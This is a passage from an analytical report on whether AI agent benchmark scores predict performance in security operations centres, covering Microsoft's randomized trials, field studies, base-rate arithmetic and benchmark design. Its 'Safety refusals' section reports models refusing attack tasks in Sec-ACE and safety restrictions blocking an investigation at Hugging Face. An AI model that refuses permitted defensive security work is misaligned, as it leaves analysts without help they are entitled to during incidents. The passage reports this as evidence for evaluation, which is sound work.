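| Three worked examples | 0.354 | 0.274 | 0.250 |
| Rules and examples from earlier runs | 0.390 | 0.311 | 0.265 |
| Three worked examples and up to three attempts | 0.563 | 0.423 | 0.378 |

With basic instructions, o3-mini did better than GPT-4o-mini. Adding one piece of advice, to use the alert tables as a reference, reversed their order and lifted GPT-4o-mini above GPT-4o when GPT-4o had only the basic instructions. Analysts usually work this way, but this benchmark's answers also come from those tables.

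The 0.563 in the last row is an upper limit on what retrying could achieve, not a forecast of how GPT-4o would perform in a SOC. After each attempt, the scoring program signals whether the agent should try again, and the best attempt counts. A SOC has no program that can check answers against the correct ones.

Tools can matter as much as instructions, but published comparisons rarely isolate their effect. SecurityInfoWatch's *Simbian launches new security benchmark with AI SOC LLM Leaderboard* describes a 2025 test by Simbian in which agents retrieved data from live security tools in a laboratory built to resemble a company. Every model completed 61% to 67% of the investigation tasks. In Simbian's 2026 test, where the models had only a database to search, all of them failed. The difference fits Simbian's argument that models need support, but the tests also used different attacks, tasks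 and scoring, so comparing them doesn't measure how much the tools contributed.

### Safety refusals

A model's score depends on whether the builder counts refusals as failures or leaves them out, as it did for Claude Opus 4.7 on SecRespond. GreyNoise reports refusal rates alongside performance so readers can consider both.

Refusals also complicate comparisons between attack and defence. In Sec-ACE, GPT-6 Cyber had the best scores for attacking systems, while Claude models led in investigation and repair. Antipov reports that seven of the eight best defensive results belong to models that Cisco did not evaluate on attacks, so the scores don't establish that some models are naturally better at attack and others at defence. 商傳媒 links this gap to safety restrictions, reporting that models which refused to carry out attacks often had the highest scores in defensive investigations. Because these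 models refused, the evaluation did not measure whether they could carry out the attacks.

The same restrictions can also block an investigation, as they did at Hugging Face. The good defensive scores in Sec-ACE suggest that this didn't happen often in its 37 scenarios. A SOC that plans to rely on a hosted model should still test it on real attack records before an emergency.

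## Whether scores reflect performance in security operations

Suppose the accountancy firm is choosing between two agents, one of which scored ten points higher on a benchmark. The difference matters to the firm only if the higher-scoring agent would also do better on next month's alerts.

To test whether scores predict performance in a security operations center (SOC), a researcher could score several agents on the benchmark, run them all on alerts that arrive later in a working SOC, and check whether they rank in the same order. Someone would have to establish the right answers independently, including by rechecking a sample of the alerts that every agent closed, since an attack that all the agents missed would otherwise go unnoticed. A SOC could also run a trial that randomly assigns an agent's help to some analysts or alerts, then compare the attacks found, the false alarms and the time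 spent with and without it. A trial can show that an agent is useful, but it can't show whether benchmark scores predict usefulness unless the same agent has also been scored on the benchmark.

Both kinds of evidence are scarce. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 studies of AI for handling alerts and found that only a small subset had production or field evidence. Even that subset is defined generously, because it includes a Microsoft trial whose participants worked in an environment built for the experiment.

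### Microsoft's randomized trials

That trial tested Security Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's security software. Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, gave it to a random half of their participants, who investigated a staged ransomware attack and a staged email fraud. The results for 147 security professionals were:

| Task | Score with Copilot | Score without | Time needed for equal accuracy |
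|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing scripts | 3.97 of 5 | 3.54 of 5 | 10.1% less (could be chance) |
| Answering questions about the incident | 3.13 of 5 | 3.15 of 5 | 20.5% less |
| Choosing a response | 2.97 of 5 | 2.95 of 5 | 26.3% more |
| Overall | 9.74 of 15 | 9.07 of 15 | 23.1% less |

The published 7% improvement comes from the overall scores. But the three task scores add up to 10.07 and 9.64, a difference of only 4%, and the paper doesn't explain the mismatch. Copilot often took over 20 seconds to open, which may be why it slowed people down on the response task, the shortest one.

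Participants also wrote a summary of the incident. Those with Copilot included 6.95 of 15 key facts on average, against 4.67 for the others, but they were free to paste in Copilot's summary. The LLM judge counted the key facts but had no instruction to look for unsupported claims, which is a serious gap. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors.

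Edelman and colleagues ran the same test on 149 novices, whose accuracy improved by 35% with Copilot. Those who used it thought it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the group without it took only 5 minutes longer. Some of that group gave up early, so the 5-minute difference probably understates the time saved. Still, people's estimates of how much time a tool saves them are weak evidence.

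A later trial tested an agent closer to those in current benchmarks. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) recruited 167 outside analysts to judge emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Each analyst judged 25 emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails the agent had flagged at the front of the queue. Another group got the same order without knowing that an agent had set it, and a control group got a random order.

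In Microsoft's product, the agent closes the emails it considers harmless and analysts review only the rest. Bono calculated from the participants' answers that, under this arrangement, they would have found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, and their F1 score would have been 77% higher. About 83% of the gain in speed came from having fewer emails to read.

Those headline figures assume an agent that makes no mistakes, because the agent made none on the 93 emails in the sample. Bono says that 80% precision and recall is closer to what Microsoft has measured on large samples. At those rates, the gain in speed falls to 5 times and the gain in F1 to 48%.

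Analysts working with the agent may catch a smaller share of malicious emails than the control group. They confirmed 88% of the malicious emails the agent had flagged. If the agent flags only 80% of all malicious emails, the analysts and agent together catch 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70%, while the control group caught 79%. Bono adjusts for the analysts' experience, finds no statistically significant difference and concludes that the faster work does not reduce protection. With 50 to 60 people in each group, the trial was too small to rule out a loss of several percentage points.

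To see how analysts handle the agent's mistakes, Bono gave some malicious emails a "not malicious" verdict with a plausible reason. Analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% in the control group. Bono takes this as a reason to let the agent close emails it judges not malicious by itself, since human review adds little. The result should also concern any SOC that relies on analysts to catch attacks the agent misses.

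In a post about its security agents, Microsoft (2026) cites "independent randomized controlled studies" that found 77% more accurate verdicts. The figure matches Bono's, and Bono works at Microsoft, so the studies may not be independent.

### Studies inside working SOCs

Several research teams have studied language models in working SOCs, though none ran a controlled trial. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts mostly asked it to explain commands and other raw telemetry or to improve their writing, and made the decisions themselves. The study didn't measure whether GPT-4's answers were right, but it suggests that a benchmark that scores only final verdicts would miss most of what these analysts wanted from a model.

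Hahn and colleagues placed two doctoral students in a multinational company's SOC for six months in 2025, where they built tools with the staff. Analysts kept using the tools and said the tools saved time, but the team made no controlled measurement. Many of the tools' limits came from the company's hardware and access rules rather than from a model's skill at investigation. The team could get only part of one graphics processor, so it chose a small model that could run on it. A tool for finding unmonitored computers stayed partly manual because the company had not approved giving a model direct access to its internal systems. A SOC with such limits may be unable to use the model that scores highest on a benchmark, or may have to run it without the tools it had in the test.

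The most detailed study of 2026 comes from a university SOC. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe 14 months of fieldwork in which two researchers worked there as analysts and built an agent called the Companion. It looks up an alert in the SOC's own systems and drafts a report, and a human analyst makes the decision. In the last months, six experienced analysts used it on 108 real tickets of their choosing. The published counts show how their final verdicts compared with the Companion's drafts:

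| Companion's draft verdict | Tickets | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts' verdicts matched the drafts' on 72 tickets (67%), and analysts reused at least some of the draft's text on 98 (91%). Banstola and colleagues stress that neither figure measures accuracy, because the analysts had read the draft before deciding. The analysts agreed with all 38 benign drafts, and nobody has independently rechecked those tickets. Analysts in Bono's trial also tended to accept a "not malicious" verdict when it was wrong, so the agreement may not mean the 38 drafts were correct.

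Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30 to 50% of their time per ticket. They recorded how long tickets took with it, but the times without it are the analysts' estimates. One analyst had estimated that, without the Companion, a routine ticket took 8 minutes and a complex one 20 to 30. With it, the analyst took a median of 20.6 minutes. The Companion could have made this analyst faster or slower, depending on how many of the tickets were complex.

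Adding screenshots affected use of the Companion more than any other change. At first it reported its look-ups only as text, and analysts used it on three tickets in four weeks. The researchers then had it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, so that analysts could see it had not made up the results. In the last four weeks, analysts used it on 48% of the SOC's tickets. Its analysis had not changed, so a benchmark that scored only its verdicts would have given it the same score before and after.

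### How rare real attacks are

Precision falls as attacks become rarer, and Axelsson showed in 2000 that even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if they are rare enough, as Ndichu and colleagues recount. If D is the share of attacks an agent escalates, F the share of harmless alerts it escalates, and p the share of all alerts that come from attacks, then:

share of escalated alerts that are real = D × p ÷ (D × p + F × (1 − p))

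SIR-Bench's published rates give D = 97.1% and F = 26.6%. The table applies them to sets of 10,000 alerts with different shares of attacks. The 11.8% attack share is the share of malicious emails in Bono's sample. The 0.01% attack share comes from a study of one large SOC, which Ndichu and colleagues cite.

| Share of alerts from attacks | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False escalations | Escalated alerts that are real |
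|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59.8% (SIR-Bench's own mix) | 5,809 | 174 | 1,069 | 84% |
| 11.8% | 1,149 | 34 | 2,345 | 33% |
| 1% | 97 | 3 | 2,633 | 3.6% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | about 0 | 2,660 | 0.04% |

Five out of six of this agent's escalations in the benchmark were real attacks, but only one in 28 would be if 1% of alerts were real. SIR-Bench's category results imply a somewhat lower rejection rate than the published total, which would lower the share to one in 33.

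For half of the alerts it escalates to be real, the agent would have to reject 87% of harmless alerts when 11.8% of all alerts are real, 99.0% when 1% are, and 99.99% when 0.01% are. In SIR-Bench, it would not have to reject any, because 60% of the alerts are real.

The agent could still be useful if 1% of alerts are real attacks. It would close about 7,270 of the 10,000 alerts, only three of them real attacks, and leave people about a quarter of the queue. Whether a SOC could accept missing those three depends on what they were. Ndichu and colleagues report that production systems typically tolerate missing fewer than 2% of attacks, and this agent misses 2.9%.

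The calculation assumes that D and F stay the same outside the benchmark, which they may not. Many alerts in a real SOC repeat a known false alarm, which an agent could learn to reject almost every time. Other false alarms may lack clear evidence that the activity was harmless, which every harmless case in SIR-Bench contains.

Much lower false-alarm rates are possible, at least for a narrow task. According to Ndichu and colleagues, Ban and others reported in 2021 that a machine-learning filter in one company's SOC caught 99.6% of alerts in a highly critical class, with a false-positive rate of 0.001%. At those rates, about nine in ten escalated alerts would be real even if only 0.01% of all alerts were. The filter used non-public features of that company's data, so nobody can tell how well it would work elsewhere.

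Estimates of how many alerts are false vary with what people count. The 1% row would match the "99% false positives" in the title of Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic's 2022 study, but that is a qualitative study of analysts' views, so the figure is not a measured rate for SOCs in general. The 0.01% figure was measured, but at a single organisation. A SOC applying the formula to itself needs its own share of alerts that are real, for the kind of alert it plans to hand over.

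### Whether people did the same cases

To show that an agent matches human analysts, an evaluation must test both on the same cases, with the same evidence, time limit and scoring rules. SIR-Bench's human figures instead come from analysts who handled different alerts, under time pressure and with incomplete information. Those alerts may have been harder or easier than the agent's cases.

The base-rate problem applies to people as well. Begimher and colleagues say analysts detect 85 to 90% of attacks and reject 70 to 80% of false alarms. At those rates, if 1% of alerts were real, only 3 to 4% of the analysts' escalations would be real attacks. That is about the same as for the agent, so the agent's low figure is not a reason to prefer people.

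Microsoft's trials have a better baseline because the control groups worked on the same material as the other groups. But the test conditions probably made the control groups perform worse than they would at work. Edelman and colleagues took away the professionals' usual tools. Bono's analysts came from outside the company and could not ask whoever reported an email whether they knew the sender.

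Bono's scoring also encouraged false alarms. Participants earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. If wrong answers earned nothing, calling an email malicious earned more points on average whenever the chance that it was malicious exceeded one in five. The control group called about a third of the harmless emails malicious, which may partly have been a sensible response to the scoring. Bono's calculation assumes that analysts never see the emails the agent has closed, so they can't raise false alarms about them. Some of the 77% improvement in F1 may therefore come from the scoring.

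The Honeynet Project's 2001 challenge, in which one panel scored every entrant's investigation of the same disk, is still a useful model for AI benchmarks. Scoring human analysts and agents this way would show how much the analysts differ from one another, as well as how the average analyst compares with an agent.

### Simbian's 95%

The strongest claim about live performance comes from Simbian, a company whose own benchmark no model has passed. The best of the 11 models it tested found an average of 46% of the attack evidence per tactic. *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail* (Williams, 2026) quotes Simbian's chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, as saying that the company has reached "95% accuracy in production enterprise environments" by combining models with additional software and outside intelligence.

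Both figures could be true, because they measure different things. In the benchmark, an agent must find every malicious event in a large log. The 95% may be the share of alerts on which Simbian's product reached the right verdict, but the article doesn't define the figure or report how many cases it covers or what share of them were real attacks.

Readers can learn very little from a 95% accuracy score unless they know what share of the alerts were real attacks. If 100 of 10,000 alerts were real, a product with 95% accuracy would make 500 mistakes. It could have caught every attack and raised 500 false alarms, or missed all 100 attacks and raised 400 false alarms.

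To make the claim checkable, Simbian would have to publish:

- what counts as one correct answer
- how many alerts and customers the figure covers, and over what period
- how many of the alerts were real attacks, with separate rates for detection and false alarms
- who decided the right answers, and whether anyone rechecked the alerts the product had closed
- how often a human corrected the product before Simbian counted its answer

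Even then, the 95% and the 46% would come from different tasks. Simbian could make a direct comparison by running its product on its own benchmark, using the same underlying model it had tested without the extra software. The difference in score would show how much the software adds on this benchmark. The result would be more convincing if someone outside Simbian ran the test, since the company sells the product and wrote the answer key.

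### What a recorded case leaves out

Most benchmarks give the agent a finished recording, which leaves out several things that make the work difficult.

One is knowledge of the organisation. Fifteen of the tickets that the Companion rated uncertain and analysts closed as benign came from one rule about tunnels, which are connections that make a private computer reachable from the internet. Such tunnels are ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but none of the Companion's tools provided this information. On 12 tickets, analysts also had to add details such as the device or its owner because the Companion's searches found nothing. A benchmark could supply such facts in a document, but then the agent would no longer have to work out that it needs them.

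An agent that takes six hours to reach the right answer can still get full marks on a recording, but at the accountancy firm the intruder took the payroll folder within 50 minutes of the email. A recorded intruder also can't react to the defender. If the firm suspended the clerk's account, a real intruder might switch to the second laptop or start deleting files.

Containment can also do harm. If an agent wrongly cut off the file server on payday, the staff might not be paid. SecRespond deducts points for risky advice that comes without a warning, but the advice does not affect anyone. The Companion does not provide evidence about such harm either, because Banstola and colleagues allowed it only to read data.

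Cai, DeStefano and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities*, try to include more of this work. Their plan for SOC-bench, from March 2026, follows the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline operator. A group of cooperating agents would do five connected tasks:

- detect the attack early
- work out which files the attackers encrypted
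- determine what data left the network
- identify the attackers' methods and who they might be
- recommend containment

Five principles guide the design. The benchmark should reproduce a past attack as the SOC saw it, with humans only supervising. It should give no hints about how one task helps with another. It should score results regardless of method. It should include the faults of real monitoring, such as late, false and missing alerts. It should not depend on what current AI systems can do.

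The data for early detection would include help-desk tickets, such as "I cannot access my files", which usually arrive after the first technical signs. The agents report at regular stages, for example every 30 minutes, and can earn up to three points per stage for judging the scale of the attack. The 39 points available for this imply 13 stages, or six and a half hours at that interval. An agent that recognises the attack late loses points for the stages it misjudged, so the score reflects speed, but only in half-hour steps. Cai and colleagues say they don't score real-time performance.

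The file task deducts points for wrong claims and for using evidence that became available only at a later stage. This improves on SIR-Bench's measures of depth and the partial credit in *ExCyTIn-Bench*, neither of which penalises false statements.

SOC-bench would still presumably lack an intruder who can respond to the agents, because the file task forbids any action against the computers and the plan relies on data from a past attack. Reproducing a famous attack also risks contamination, because a model may already know from press reports that the attack was ransomware, which is one of the things it is asked to determine. Disguising the attack would reduce that risk but depart from the principle of reproducing it faithfully.

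Cai and colleagues argue that a system that does remarkably well on SOC-bench should also do so in real operations, because the tasks depend on one another as they do in real work. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they don't test it. They have published a conceptual design, without results from any agent.

### Benchmarks as a filter

A SOC can still use benchmarks to rule out agents. If an agent misses an intruder's foothold on a copied disk, with no deadline and nobody interfering, it will probably miss a similar one during a real attack, whereas finding the foothold shows only that the agent can do so under easy conditions. Fifteen of the 23 models tested on SecRespond's SSH-Miner host missed such a foothold.

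This reasoning works only if the test is no harder than the job. The Cyber Defense Benchmark withholds the alerts that an agent in a SOC would normally start from, so failing it is a poor reason to reject an agent meant for triage. A benchmark used as a filter is also unreliable for choosing between agents with similar scores, since changing the instructions can reverse their order.

Benchmarks are also much quicker than field studies. Simbian compared 11 models in a single test, while Banstola and colleagues took 14 months of fieldwork to collect 108 tickets, most of them handled with a single model. No SOC could try dozens of models that way. A SOC could instead use a benchmark to rule out models that refuse to read attack records, can't write a valid query or miss obvious intrusions, and then have its analysts test the two or three that remain.

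A SOC can test an agent on its own past alerts as a step between a public benchmark and a live trial. For alert filters, Ndichu and colleagues recommend developing the system on earlier alerts, testing it on later ones and reporting whether its performance declines over time. For systems that rank alerts, they recommend comparing the ranking with a simple sort by severity. Such a test uses the SOC's real mix of attacks and false alarms, but the labels would come from the SOC's own analysts and include their mistakes.
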